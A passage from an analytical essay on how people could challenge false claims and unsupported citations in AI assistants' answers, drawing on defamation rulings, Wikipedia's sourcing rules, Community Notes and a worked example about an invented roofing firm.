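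The judges rejected Google's argument that users could check the links for themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. They called the summary "a self-contained statement with independently comprehensible content", according to Connor, who covered the ruling for the German broadcaster DW. They reasoned that the software had drawn on several websites and arranged the material in a way that none of them had, so the result was more than a list of links. Pew's finding that people rarely click the links in these summaries supports the judges on this point. Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not final.

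American courts have been less consistent. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected radio host Mark Walters's claim against OpenAI. ChatGPT had given a journalist false information about Walters, but the journalist had not believed it, and the judge held that a statement is not defamatory if its reader doesn't take it as fact. Wolf River's customers did believe what they read. Wolf River is also not a public figure, so it has to prove only that Google was negligent. A public figure would have to prove that Google knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was, which is hard to show when the claim came from software that writes by predicting words.

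Conservative activist Robby Starbuck has sued both Meta and Google. Meta's chatbot had falsely placed him at the attack on the US Capitol. He settled with Meta in August 2025, and the company took him on as an adviser on its AI. In July 2026 Google failed to get his suit dismissed (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026), which means only that the case can continue.

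Even a strong case may well not end in a public ruling. The law firm Haynes Boone describes a suit against Microsoft that a court sent to arbitration, which is private. Nina Brown, a professor of media law, told reporters that she expects companies to settle any case they might lose. The person who sued then gets money or a private fix, and nobody else learns what the company did wrong or what it changed.

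Suing is also expensive, and a judgment helps few people besides the winner. The Munich injunction covers false claims about two publishers, so the next company that Google's software confuses with a fraudster has to bring its own case. The ruling may still change how AI systems treat everyone. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, expects them to stop naming businesses whose identity is ambiguous. A small firm with a common name could then disappear from the answers and have no false statement to sue over.

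## Which of Wikipedia's mechanisms carry over to assistants

The Munich injunction stopped Google from repeating false claims about two publishers, while one request for comment on Wikipedia settled how editors should treat the *Daily Mail* in every article. Assistants could use decisions that apply that broadly, but Wikipedia's editors work on shared pages, whereas an assistant writes a new text for each person who asks. The table compares seven of Wikipedia's mechanisms in light of this difference.

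| Mechanism | Its job on Wikipedia | What made it work there | Do assistants meet that condition? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | Makes whoever adds a claim find a source for it | Other editors can remove a claim that has no source | No. Readers can't remove anything, but software can check claims before anyone reads them | Carries over if changed |
| "Citation needed" flags | Warn readers and invite someone to find a source | The sentence stays on a shared page until an editor deals with it | Partly. A flag can warn the reader, but nobody returns to fix the answer | Carries over, as a warning only |
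| Public source ratings | Settle repeated disputes about a source once | The same sources recur, and anyone can read the discussions | Sources recur, but companies don't publish their choices | Carries over |
| Open noticeboard | Lets people outside a dispute decide it | Volunteers care about the result, and the site's owner stays out | No. The company decides complaints about its own product | Carries over if changed |
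| Page history and reversal | Shows who changed what, and lets editors undo it | Each article has one current version | No. Answers have no current version, but decisions about sources and claims can | Carries over if changed |
| Quick removal of harmful claims about people | Keeps badly sourced accusations off the page during an argument | Editors can judge the source without knowing who is complaining | Mostly. Software can test the source before showing the claim | Carries over if changed |
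| Sanctions on editors | Stop people who misuse sources and deter others | Editors value their accounts and reputations | No. A model has neither | Does not carry over |

### No shared page to correct

A Wikipedia article has one current version, so when an editor removes a footnote, the next reader sees the change. If two people ask an assistant when a bridge opened, they get separate answers, perhaps with different links, and correcting one helps only the person reading it.

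People can still dispute something that recurs across answers, such as a website the assistant often uses. Software can recognise the website's address and apply a decision about the site to every later answer. A decision about a recurring claim is harder to apply. An assistant might write that a bridge opened in 1931, that it has carried traffic since 1931, or that it is 95 years old. A language model can recognise that these mean the same thing, but it must also allow the true statement that construction began in 1931, which uses nearly the same words.

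A user's correction can carry over to later versions of an answer. *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026) describes an academic search tool that stores each correction with an identifier for the source that supports it. Whenever the tool rewrites the text, it adds the stored corrections to the model's instructions and tells the model to use the new wording exactly, so the user never has to repeat a correction.

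However, each correction applies only in that user's workspace. A company that applied corrections to all users would have to decide which ones to accept, otherwise anyone could insert text into everyone's answers. It would also collect too many to include in every set of instructions, so the software would have to search for the relevant ones, as it does for web pages.

When each correction helps only one person, many people also have to make corrections. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform where AI agents take part in group discussions on people's behalf. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through one of the platform's own agents, only 8 had revised one. The agents may have represented most of the others accurately, so the figure doesn't show how many mistakes went uncorrected. The platform also had no way to distinguish corrections of the agent from changes of mind, and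 it applied revisions only to later discussions.

Few of Wikipedia's readers check sources either, but when one person makes a correction, every later reader benefits. On Habermolt, by contrast, eight people could correct only their own agents.

For the same reason, a history of an assistant's past answers would do little to help reverse mistakes, since nobody will read those answers again. A history of decisions would be more useful, because it could show who chose 1931 as the year construction began, when they chose it, and on what evidence. If reviewers later reversed the decision, the answers would change too. Wikipedia's editors were able to correct their rating of 112 Ukraine because they could see from the record that nobody had discussed the channel.

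### Correcting the page the assistant reads

Sometimes the mistake comes from a web page. If the town's website gives the wrong date for the bridge, Ana can write to the town, without help from any company that runs an assistant. Once the town fixes the page, every assistant that retrieves it afterwards will get the right date. The page's owner usually has a reason to get the facts right. If the page is on Wikipedia, Ana can correct it herself.

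There is little evidence on how well or how fast this works. Semrush's *How Feature Upvote fixed Google’s wrong AI Overview answer* reports that within days a software company got Google to stop giving a wrong answer about its API, the interface that lets other programs connect to its product. Semrush sells tools for tracking how businesses appear in search, so it has more reason to publicise successes than failures. Its account shows that a quick correction is possible, but not that it is normal. Google's false claims about Wolf River were still appearing 14 months after Wolf River found them.

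Copies make correction at the source less effective. Suppose *m* pages mention the bridge, *w* of them give the wrong date, and an assistant retrieves *n* of the pages at random. The chance that it reads at least one wrong page is

$$P(\text{at least one wrong page}) = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-w}{n}}{\binom{m}{n}}$$

If an assistant retrieves five of 20 pages at random, and four of the 20 are wrong, the chance that it retrieves at least one wrong page is 72%. Correcting one of the four lowers that chance only to 60%. Real search engines don't choose pages at random, so correcting a page that ranks near the top, as Wikipedia's often do, should help more. Correcting the original before other sites copy it also helps.

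Correcting the source can't help when the assistant made the mistake itself. None of the four pages that Google linked to claimed that the attorney general was suing Wolf River, so no page needed correcting. A claim the assistant learned in training may not have come from any page that still exists.

Businesses and propagandists can publish pages that they want assistants to repeat. That is one reason assistants need some way to rate sources.

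### Rating sources in public

Wikipedia's source ratings need the least change to work for assistants. In Amani and colleagues' test, ten websites supplied almost half of the search results that GPT-5.3 received, so a decision about one of them would affect many answers. AI companies would have to publish which sites their search engines favour, explain why, and let people challenge those choices.

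Wikipedia's editors wrote their source ratings for an encyclopedia, so the ratings may not suit assistants. The 2022 version of Wikipedia's perennial sources list warns that a source may suit some uses and not others. Software that read only the rating would miss this warning. People also ask assistants about things an encyclopedia doesn't cover, such as which running shoes to buy.

Adopting the list would also give organised groups more reason to try to influence it. A group that wins a request for comment now changes what Wikipedia's articles may cite. If every assistant followed the list, the same win would also change their answers. Several lists from different bodies would limit the damage if a group captured one of them, but the lists would disagree, and companies would have to explain which one they followed.

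Most websites have no rating. In *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2024) tried to rate them by training a program on Wikipedia's edit histories. The program used 52 measures of how editors had treated a website, such as how many articles cited it, how long the citations lasted and who removed them, but nothing about what the website published. In English articles about climate change, it identified 83% of the websites that editors had rated unreliable, and 83% of the websites it marked as unreliable had that rating. Websites were more likely to be reliable if their citations lasted longer, and less likely if the citations were removed by registered editors rather than people without accounts.

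The program did about as well on large Wikipedia editions in other languages but worse on medium-sized ones. Researchers trained and tested it on English Wikipedia's ratings, so the results measure agreement with those editors, not accuracy, and the program will copy any bias the editors have.

An assistant could use such estimates as a starting point for unrated sites, but it couldn't produce them from its own answers. A citation that lasts for years on Wikipedia has survived the attention of other editors, whereas repeating a citation in private answers doesn't expose it to that scrutiny.

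### Claims with no source behind them

When a claim comes from an assistant's training, nobody can rate or correct its source, because nobody can identify that source. *wiki ai*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical language model that could identify which parts of its training text led to an answer, but says this may be too hard.

Wikipedia's burden of proof applies wherever a claim came from, and an assistant could meet it too. Before showing a claim, the assistant would look for a passage that supports it and display the passage beside the claim. If it found none, it would leave the claim out or mark it as unsourced. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, editors who disagree about whether a source supports a sentence are expected to share the relevant quotations. An assistant could provide the quotation every time, since it already has the text.

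A language model can also compare a sentence with a web page in seconds, much faster than a person can, and the company that produces the text can pay for the checking. The amount of checking can therefore grow with the amount of writing, unlike on Wikipedia.

Checks that are easy to run aren't necessarily reliable. Automatic judges disagreed widely about which citations were unsupported, and a program that searches for a page to match a claim may find a copy of the original mistake. A company could also appear to meet the burden by adding more links. *How Do LLMs Cite?* tests ways to make a model add missing citations and drop spurious ones by adjusting its internal components. The paper also warns that explanations increase people's trust even when they are misleading. People who rely on AI because they lack expertise are the least able to notice that a link doesn't support the claim. The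 company therefore has to check both that a claim has a link and that the source supports it.

Like Wikipedia, an assistant doesn't need a citation for every sentence. It could cite sources for dates, statistics and accusations, and for anything the user has just disputed. Alnasser and colleagues found that disputing an answer seldom produces a source. If the assistant had the burden of proof, an objection would lead it to search for evidence.

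When an assistant can't find a source, it can flag the claim as unsourced, as Wikipedia does. But the flag can only warn the reader, because nobody will come back to the answer to add a source.

The warning is useful only if it is usually right. Suppose 15% of an assistant's claims lack support, and its checker flags 80% of those along with 10% of the supported claims. Then about four flags in ten will be wrong, and readers may learn to ignore the warnings. If the checker flags only 2% of supported claims, about one flag in eight will be wrong.

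### Harmful claims about people

Wikipedia's rule on accusations suits assistants well because software can apply it before anyone reads the accusation. An assistant would leave out any sentence that makes a damaging claim about an identifiable person unless a reliable source directly supports the claim.

ChatGPT's story about Holmen would have failed this test because it had no source, as would Google's claim about Wolf River, because none of its four links supported it. Wolf River is a company, and Wikipedia's policy on biographies mainly protects people, but under its verifiability policy, editors also should not leave in poorly sourced material that could damage the reputation of "existing groups".

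The rule also makes it less important who is complaining, because the outcome depends on the source. Holmen wouldn't have to prove his identity to get an unsourced murder story removed, and the mayor's denial wouldn't be enough to remove a well-documented account of a bribe.

The main drawback is that the assistant will sometimes suppress true accusations, as Wikipedia's editors do when only one publication has reported something. Readers couldn't tell that anything was missing, and they would have no page history to check. A notice that the assistant had withheld an accusation about a mayor would hardly be fair, since readers would suspect the mayor of wrongdoing. The company would have to keep its record of withheld accusations out of the assistant's answers and let the accused person and outside reviewers inspect it.

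The software must also identify people correctly, so that its support test doesn't accept a reliable report about a different person with the same name. When a sentence fails the test, the software should withhold only that sentence, not everything about the name.

### Who decides

Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that the summaries "can and will make mistakes", advises readers to check important information in more than one place, and asks them to send feedback to Google. Readers therefore have to do the checking themselves, while Google judges their complaints.

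The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, leaves disputes about sources to volunteers. In 2024, 120 editors spent two months discussing whether the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, was a reliable source. They rated it generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. More than 40 Jewish organisations criticised the decision, and the Foundation replied that it does not intervene in such matters. Readers may think the editors were wrong, but the Foundation did not choose the rating.

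An AI company can't stay out of disputes in the same way while it alone controls what its assistant shows. It may have a commercial relationship with the publisher whose reliability is in question, and it has more reason to fix an embarrassing mistake about a celebrity than an obscure one about Holmen. The best remedy is to have someone outside the company decide these disputes.

A Munich court held Google responsible for its AI summaries, partly because treating them as ordinary search results would leave the people they harm without a legal remedy, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the court's order. Canadian Lawyer's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* reported that it must also pay 80% of the legal costs. Google replied that the case concerned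 "specific and narrow errors" and not how its summaries work in general.

*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes a case in which a court applied an unusual theory of liability to an ordinary false claim. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) reports that by October 2026 two German courts were treating AI answers as the platform's own speech. These rulings give companies a reason to prevent false claims, but courts are too slow and expensive for minor disputes, such as when a bridge opened.

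An independent panel could handle such disputes if companies agreed in advance to apply its decisions, but it might have no real power. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for holding the makers of AI applications accountable, warns that a governance committee may meet without any record of having changed a deployment decision. The panel would therefore need to publish how many of its rulings changed later answers, and outsiders would need to be able to test this by asking the same questions repeatedly.

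A panel would also need rules against flooding. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) sets out such rules for group discussions that a language model summarises. A participant who thinks the summary misrepresents them submits the disputed clause, their original contribution and an explanation of up to 100 words. The system aims to review the challenge within four hours, passes unresolved ones to human facilitators and logs the outcome. Everyone gets three challenges per round, plus an extra allowance for people from under-represented groups. If a group makes up a share $p_k$ of the participants, each member gets

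$$3 + 2(1 - p_k)$$

Under this limit, each member of a group making up 10% of participants gets nearly five challenges, compared with about three for each member of a group making up 90%. The limit would reduce the advantage that stamina gives organised groups, such as the editors who made 39 changes to one article in an afternoon. But it works only if the people running the system know who is taking part. On a public website, one person could open ten accounts and get ten allowances, and Wikipedia's limits on new accounts haven't stopped banned editors from returning under other names.

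It would also be safer not to turn every ruling into a general rule. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) describes agents that classify and label a company's data. The agents attach evidence to each proposed label, and an employee can challenge the label before it enters the company's records. A separate check determines which of these decisions will guide later cases, and specialists debate only the uncertain ones. The paper's examples are synthetic or illustrative, and it leaves open whether the agents improve by learning from past corrections. Separating single cases from general rules still seems sensible for assistants. If reviewers accept Ana's complaint that a newspaper got the bridge's date wrong, they should correct the date without downgrading the newspaper.

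### Why volunteers would bother

Wikipedia's editors work without pay for a nonprofit, and anyone may reuse what they write. An AI company would be asking people to improve a commercial product for nothing.

Community Notes is a system in which volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts on social media. X launched it in 2021, Meta later adopted it for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and YouTube was testing a version in 2025. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes that people and language models should both write notes, while people alone decide which ones to show.

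The same division of work could suit disputes about citations. Software could find the page, highlight the passage and draft the case for each side, and volunteers could judge whether the source supports the claim. Community Notes is a weaker model for that judgment, because people rate a note as helpful or unhelpful and nobody has to write out reasons that others could challenge.

When a Community Notes volunteer's note appears under a post, everyone who sees the post can read it. A volunteer who corrected an assistant's citation would see no such result, because the corrected answers would go privately to other users. Publishing the decisions would help, especially if several companies applied them, since the work would then not belong to one company. Where a dispute affects a company's revenue or somebody's reputation, paid reviewers would probably be more dependable than volunteers.

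Many volunteers can also help assistants without working for the companies that make them. An editor who corrects a Wikipedia article can improve the answers of any assistant that later retrieves it.

### Why sanctions don't carry over

The risk of being blocked gives Wikipedia's editors a reason to be careful, but a model's next answer doesn't depend on whether anyone caught its last mistake, unless the company changes the model or its instructions. The company could withdraw the model, but it would lose the good answers along with the bad, and the replacement might not cite sources any better.

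Wikipedia's topic ban, which stops an editor from working on one subject, is the closest model for restricting an assistant. If an assistant often cited medical papers for claims they didn't support, the company could limit it to quoting sources directly on medical questions until an audit showed improvement. This would protect readers, but it wouldn't deter the assistant from citing papers wrongly.

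Only people and companies can be deterred, and a company has money and a reputation to lose. Its assistant also produces enough answers for auditors to measure how often its citations fail, which they couldn't do for an editor who adds five sentences a month. A regulator could therefore fine a company for a high failure rate. But PwC's audit and others showed that the rate depends heavily on who or what judges the citations, so a company facing a fine would dispute the choice of judge. Regulators would first need to settle on a method of judging and test it against the judgments of people who had read the sources in full.

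A panel would still need the power to sanction people who file disputes. If it couldn't exclude someone for inventing evidence, it would soon spend most of its time on the worst complaints.

### A correction tool like a wiki

*wiki ai* warns that language models could come to resemble social media and compete for people's attention. It argues that they should be more like Wikipedia, where anyone who notices a mistake can correct it. This is a good explanation of why Wikipedia might become more trustworthy over time, and *wiki ai* argues that language models lack such an explanation.

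The proposed remedy is a "corrections wizard". A user highlights something the AI got wrong and either types a correction or explains the problem and lets the AI suggest one. The AI's suggestion shows whether it understood the problem. Next, the user changes the AI's standing instructions so that it does better in future. The system can store the change as a separate file that the AI opens only when it is relevant. The user then tests the new instructions in other situations for unwanted effects. When the instructions grow too long, the developer trains the model further to build them in.

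If an assistant confuses the start of a bridge's construction with its opening, a new instruction to check which event a date refers to could also prevent mistakes about other bridges. But changing the assistant's instructions can affect answers on subjects the user never considered, whereas Ben can see everything he has changed when he edits a sentence on Wikipedia. The wizard's tests help, but they cover only the situations somebody thought to include.

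The post is less clear about who would approve changes to an assistant that everyone shares. It suggests that a collective version might need Wikipedia's detailed governance, and that people may have to invent the tool before the institution. Its most developed example avoids the problem because one scholar approves the changes. The scholar puts a language model trained on their own ideas on their website, reads visitors' arguments with it, and decides whether to revise the model or their own opinion. Readers can choose between a stable version that the scholar has approved and one with newer, unreviewed changes. The scholar is the right person to decide whether the model reflects their views, but has no special authority over facts such as when a bridge opened. For a shared assistant, the wizard would let people make corrections, but an independent body would still have to decide which ones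 to accept.

### Community-governed knowledge graphs

In *How should AI knowledge be governed?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose moving a teaching AI's assumptions about learning out of the model and into a public map of concepts, which they call an Open Cognitive Graph. The graph records, for example, which concept a student must understand before another, and which misconceptions are common. Each entry names the experts who contributed it, the evidence for it and the date it was last validated. A language model talks to the students, but it has to follow the graph.

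The graph has a "trunk" of widely accepted material, which changes only after collective review, and "branches" in which communities adapt it to their own needs. In the paper's example, teachers notice that students struggle to move from energy as a property of objects to energy as something a system conserves. They propose adding two steps, one on energy transfer and one on system boundaries. Software checks that the change creates no circular requirements, researchers compare it with existing studies, and some students try it out. The teachers adopt it in their branch, and after a committee approves it for the trunk, every student gets the improved lesson. A public log records the change, and maintainers can restore an earlier version if something goes badly wrong.

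In principle, this meets all five conditions for contestable attribution: people can see the reason behind the AI's behaviour, they can object to it, someone other than the model decides, the decision applies to everyone, and people can reopen it. But the example is hypothetical, and the researchers assume that changing the graph will reliably change the model's behaviour. A model can cite a document without having used it, and it might do the same with the graph. A real test would change an entry in the graph and count how often the model's explanations changed to match.

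The approach also suits an assistant for introductory science better than one that answers questions about anything, because a school subject has a manageable number of concepts that change slowly. Covering every town's bridge would mean building another Wikipedia. Li and colleagues accept that community decisions are slower than a company's, and suggest starting with a small graph of core concepts and serious misconceptions.

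Li and colleagues propose keeping rival versions in separate branches when experts disagree or the question depends on values. This is reasonable for different teaching methods but riskier for history, because a group like the administrators of Croatian Wikipedia could run a branch for years and present its version as one legitimate alternative. Corrections to the trunk do pass to the branches, but the committee would have to be willing to rule that a community's version was false, and Li and colleagues want it to avoid deciding substantive controversies.

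### Governing AI as a commons

A commons is a resource that a community manages under its own rules. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that had lasted for generations, and identified eight principles they tended to follow. For example, members could help change the rules, monitor one another, resolve conflicts cheaply and impose heavier penalties for more serious offences. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies these principles to the data, computing power, models, shared knowledge and energy that AI depends on.

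Wikipedia follows many of Ostrom's principles. It has talk pages for resolving conflicts, edit histories for monitoring, and sanctions that run from a warning to a topic ban to a site-wide ban. Garrido-Merchán judges graduated sanctions to be among the least developed parts of AI commons. For example, a group that trains a model together can usually do little about a member who contributes corrupted data except expel them. This is an assessment of the literature, not a measurement, but it suggests that communities governing AI would find sanctions difficult even if all the offenders were people.

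Garrido-Merchán also argues that if a community controls only one of AI's ingredients, whoever controls the others can take back the benefits. With source ratings, a community might run an excellent public list while a company controlled the search engine and the model. The company could then advertise its sources as community-rated while giving the ratings almost no weight. Garrido-Merchán describes a similar problem, "openwashing", in which developers publish a model's weights but keep its training data private. To prevent a company from misrepresenting its use of the ratings, the community would need to see how the search ranking used them.

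Shared governance also takes considerable effort, and some forms of it are easy to capture. Garrido-Merchán warns that when members vote with tokens they can buy, the wealthiest can take control, and that few people may take part. Weighing arguments, as Wikipedia does, prevents editors from buying influence this way, but it doesn't prevent low participation.

Free-riding is another problem. Anyone can use a shared list without using it up, but somebody has to maintain it, and the companies that gain most may contribute least. AI companies could build Wikipedia's ratings into their products now and leave volunteers to handle the extra disputes. Garrido-Merchán discusses licences that require users of a shared resource to give something back. For source ratings, a company could owe money, staff time or access to its records of disputed citations, but Garrido-Merchán lists enforcing such licences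 as an open problem.

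## A worked example of a contestable citation

When somebody complains about one sentence, public source ratings, a burden of proof and reviewers from outside the company would have to work together. Suppose Ana, who needs a new roof, asks an assistant about Harrow Roofing, an invented firm. The assistant tells her that the state attorney general is suing Harrow for taking deposits and abandoning jobs, and it links to a genuine newspaper article. The article is about a lawsuit against three other roofers. It mentions Harrow once, because some of those roofers' customers later hired Harrow to finish the work. Ana hires somebody else and tells Harrow's owner why.

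### The record behind the sentence

Harrow's owner never saw the answer and may not be able to reproduce it, so the company has to store a record whenever it shows a cited claim. For Ana's answer, the record would contain:

- the claim, reduced to one statement: the attorney general is suing Harrow Roofing
- the passage that the assistant offered as evidence, which reports the suit against the other three firms
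- an archived copy of the whole article as it stood when the assistant read it
- the date and time
- the versions of the model and the search tool

A reviewer can use the archived copy to read the passage that mentions Harrow and see whether the newspaper has since changed the page. The company can use the model version to check whether one release confuses defendants more often than another.

Parts of such a record already exist. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about AI legislation. It divides 3,653 document versions into 812,537 passages and records each passage's version, page and position in the text, so a footnote opens the exact words in the version the answer used. The system also checks each statement and removes it if no passage supports it. On 360 test questions, it found 83.0% of the evidence it needed with this check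 on and 76.5% with it off, probably because a failed check can trigger another search.

AI-Voyager works mostly from a library that its developers collected. An assistant that searches the open web would have to copy every page it cites, and some publishers would object. The company could show the public only the disputed passage and let reviewers read the full copy.

### Four objections and four checks

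Ana can send Harrow's owner a link to the record without sharing her conversation. The owner then chooses one or more reasons for objecting, and each leads to a different check.

| Objection | Check | Effect if reviewers agree |
|---|---|---|
| Does not support | Read the archived page and compare it with the claim | The assistant can't cite that page for that claim |
| Unreliable | Examine the publisher's record of errors, inventions and corrections | The source gets a lower rating, perhaps only for some subjects |
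| Outdated | Compare the archived page with the live one and with newer reports | The assistant gives the newer fact, or dates the old one |
| Harms a person | Hide the claim, then look for a strong source that directly supports it | The claim stays out until somebody finds such a source |

If the company treated the owner's complaint as one about reliability, reviewers would find that the newspaper is careful and might wrongly reject the complaint. If they upheld it, they would punish the newspaper for the assistant's mistake.

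The checks also take different amounts of work. Anyone who can read the article can see that it doesn't accuse Harrow, so one reviewer can settle the matter in minutes. A newspaper's reliability affects thousands of other claims, so judging it calls for a longer public discussion. The "outdated" check depends mainly on dates. If the state had sued Harrow in March and a court had dismissed the case in May, the article would support the claim, but the answer would still mislead Ana in June.

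Harrow's owner chooses "does not support" and "harms a person". Although a firm isn't a person, this one has the owner's name on it, so an accusation against the firm is also an accusation against the owner. Because the owner chose "harms a person", the software hides the claim before a reviewer reads the article. The owner only has to show that the article doesn't report a lawsuit, not that no lawsuit exists, which would be hard to prove.

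### The decision and later answers

The reviewer finds the only mention of Harrow in the archived copy, upholds the objection and publishes a reason: "The article reports a lawsuit against three roofing firms. It names this company only as the one that finished some of their jobs. An assistant may describe the company as a defendant only if it has a source that does so."

From then on, before anybody sees a new claim about Harrow, the software compares it with the claim in the decision, however the assistant words it. Meta's *Community Notes*, a help page about the volunteer corrections on its social networks, describes a similar step. If enough contributors agree, Meta copies a note from one post to identical or nearly identical posts. An assistant's claims vary more than copied posts do, so reviewers would need to check a sample of the matches for mistakes.

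The decision covers one claim and one article. If the assistant repeats the accusation with a different link, that link has to pass the support check too. If the state sues Harrow next year, a report that names Harrow as a defendant will pass, and the assistant can tell people about the case.

Harrow's owner, the newspaper or any reader can appeal to reviewers who did not make the first decision. An appeal must point out a mistake in the reason given for that decision or offer new evidence. For example, the newspaper might have corrected its article to add Harrow to the list of defendants. The reviewers would compare the live page with the archived copy, and if the correction was genuine, they would reverse the decision for later answers but keep the original in the log. The accusation would stay hidden during the appeal, but an ordinary claim, such as Harrow's opening date, could stay up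 with a warning.

### What has to stay private

The public log needs the article, the type of claim, the reason and the date, but not Ana's conversation, which might contain her address or budget. Amani and colleagues had the consent of everyone whose chats they studied, but still decided not to publish the chats and to delete them within three years of the study's end. Ana has given no such consent, so the company should copy only the claim and its evidence into the dispute file.

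The complainant's name and any legal letters should also stay out of the log, unless the complainant wants to publish them. The wording of the accusation could go on a page that people can open but search engines are told to skip, so that other assistants don't repeat it.

Reviewers also need some protection, since people from the *Daily Mail* reportedly visited a relative of the editor who proposed its ban. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026) warns that governments or others may identify contributors from their patterns of behaviour, even when the platform hides their names. A stable pseudonym would let readers compare a reviewer's decisions over time, but it would also make those patterns easier to find.

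This process clearly meets the first two of the five conditions for contestable attribution, because Harrow's owner can see the article behind the claim and object to it. Whether it meets the third depends on who pays and appoints the reviewers, and whether it meets the fourth depends on whether software can recognise the claim when it is reworded. It meets the fifth only in part, because some of the record is closed. Independent auditors bound by confidentiality could read the closed files and report whether the published reasons match them.

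### Fifty million claims a day

Harrow's case took one reviewer perhaps 20 minutes. Suppose, with invented but plausible figures, that an assistant shows *N* = 50 million cited claims a day and that a share *u* = 30% of them lack support. PwC's audit found failure rates between 23% and 61% for the models of the three largest American developers, so 30% is on the low side. Suppose also that readers open one citation in 300, as they do on Wikipedia, that they notice every error they open, and that they report one in 20 of those. The number of full-time reviewers is

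$$\frac{N \times u \times \frac{1}{300} \times \frac{1}{20} \times 20 \text{ minutes}}{8 \text{ hours} \times 60} \approx 104$$

There would be 15 million unsupported claims a day. Readers would notice 50,000 and report 2,500, which would take 833 hours to review. Because reports arrive every day and reviewers have weekends off, the company would need about 146 reviewers. If readers opened 1% of links, as Pew found for Google's summaries, it would need three times as many. A large company could afford either number.

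The more serious problem is the errors that reviewers would never see. Readers would notice only one error in 300 and report one in 6,000. Even those rates assume that everyone who opens a page reads it closely enough to spot the error. Gaikwad and colleagues watched 24 people use AI-Voyager and found that they took citations as a sign that an answer was well grounded but rarely opened them.

Software therefore has to check claims before readers see them. Suppose a checker is wrong 7% of the time, as the automatic judges seemed to be in Amani and colleagues' small test. It would then make 3.5 million mistakes a day. If it were equally accurate on good and bad citations, the results would be:

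| | Checker passes | Checker flags |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million supported claims | 32.55 million | 2.45 million |
| 15 million unsupported claims | 1.05 million | 13.95 million |

If the assistant dropped every flagged claim, the unsupported share of what readers see would fall from 30% to about 3%. Readers would report only about 175 errors a day, which seven reviewers could handle. But the assistant would also drop 2.45 million sound claims, and readers couldn't report those mistakes because they would never see the claims. The assistant could instead show ordinary flagged claims with a warning, so that readers could object to the flag, and still withhold accusations.

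People can't recheck all 3.5 million mistakes, which would take about 146,000 reviewers, but they can measure how often the checker is wrong. Another 42 reviewers could read a random sample of 1,000 claims a day, enough to estimate a 7% error rate to within about 1.6 percentage points. The daily samples would reveal a decline in the checker's accuracy even if no reader complained.

### How interested parties could flood the process

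If the three roofers who really are defendants want the article gone, they can file a "does not support" objection against every accurate claim about their lawsuit. A language model can write each objection in seconds, but a reviewer needs 20 minutes to reject it. Ten thousand false objections a day would take 417 reviewers, four times the number that handled the genuine ones, and Harrow's owner would have to wait in the same queue.

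Limits on filing help against this. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe how X controls the AI programs that have been allowed to propose notes since September 2025. Each program first has to pass quality tests on 50 notes. For example, at least 95% of its links must work. After that, its daily allowance depends on its hit rate:

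$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{helpful} - \text{not helpful}}{\text{all rated notes}}$$

A program with a 10% hit rate may submit 50 notes a day, and one with a 20% hit rate may submit 500. A dispute process could use the same formula, counting objections that reviewers upheld or rejected instead of helpful and unhelpful notes. Somebody like Harrow's owner, who may never file another objection, would need a small allowance that doesn't depend on past results. An attacker could still get around the limit with extra accounts.

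Filing limits don't stop people from turning up to vote. *Get Noted* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025) describes a post on X which claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. Contributors attached a corrective note about three hours after it was proposed. The account that made the post then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and after about a day the note lost its "helpful" status. The reporters found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another. Notes often lose that status without any known campaign, so the timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused it, but the case shows how little effort such an attempt takes.

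### Agreement among people who usually disagree

Community Notes has a defence against one-sided voting. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the platform replaced a simple majority rule on 28 February 2022 with a "bridging" algorithm, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

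$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is how generous this user's ratings are. The user's viewpoint is $f_u$ and the note's is $f_n$, and their product is large when the two match. The algorithm learns viewpoints only from past ratings, so nobody labels a user as left-wing or right-wing. The note's score is $i_n$, the helpfulness that remains after accounting for the other terms.

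The software chooses the values that bring predicted ratings closest to real ones, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is 0.15 for the note's score ($i_n$) and 0.03 for its viewpoint ($f_n$), according to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026). The algorithm therefore attributes support to shared views first, and raises the score only if shared views don't fully explain the support. X shows a note if $i_n$ is at least 0.40, $f_n$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further tests. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), a note with a score below −0.05 is marked "Not Helpful".

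Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty acts like about nine extra ratings of zero on every note. If a note has *k* ratings, and $\bar{r}$ is the average amount by which they exceed what the users' generosity and viewpoints predict, then

$$i_n = \bar{r} \times \frac{k}{k + 8.97}$$

Suppose 20 people vote on a proposed ruling that a tabloid is unreliable. Each would normally give a rating of 0.2, and each has a viewpoint of +0.8 or −0.8. Keeping those numbers fixed, the algorithm gives these results:

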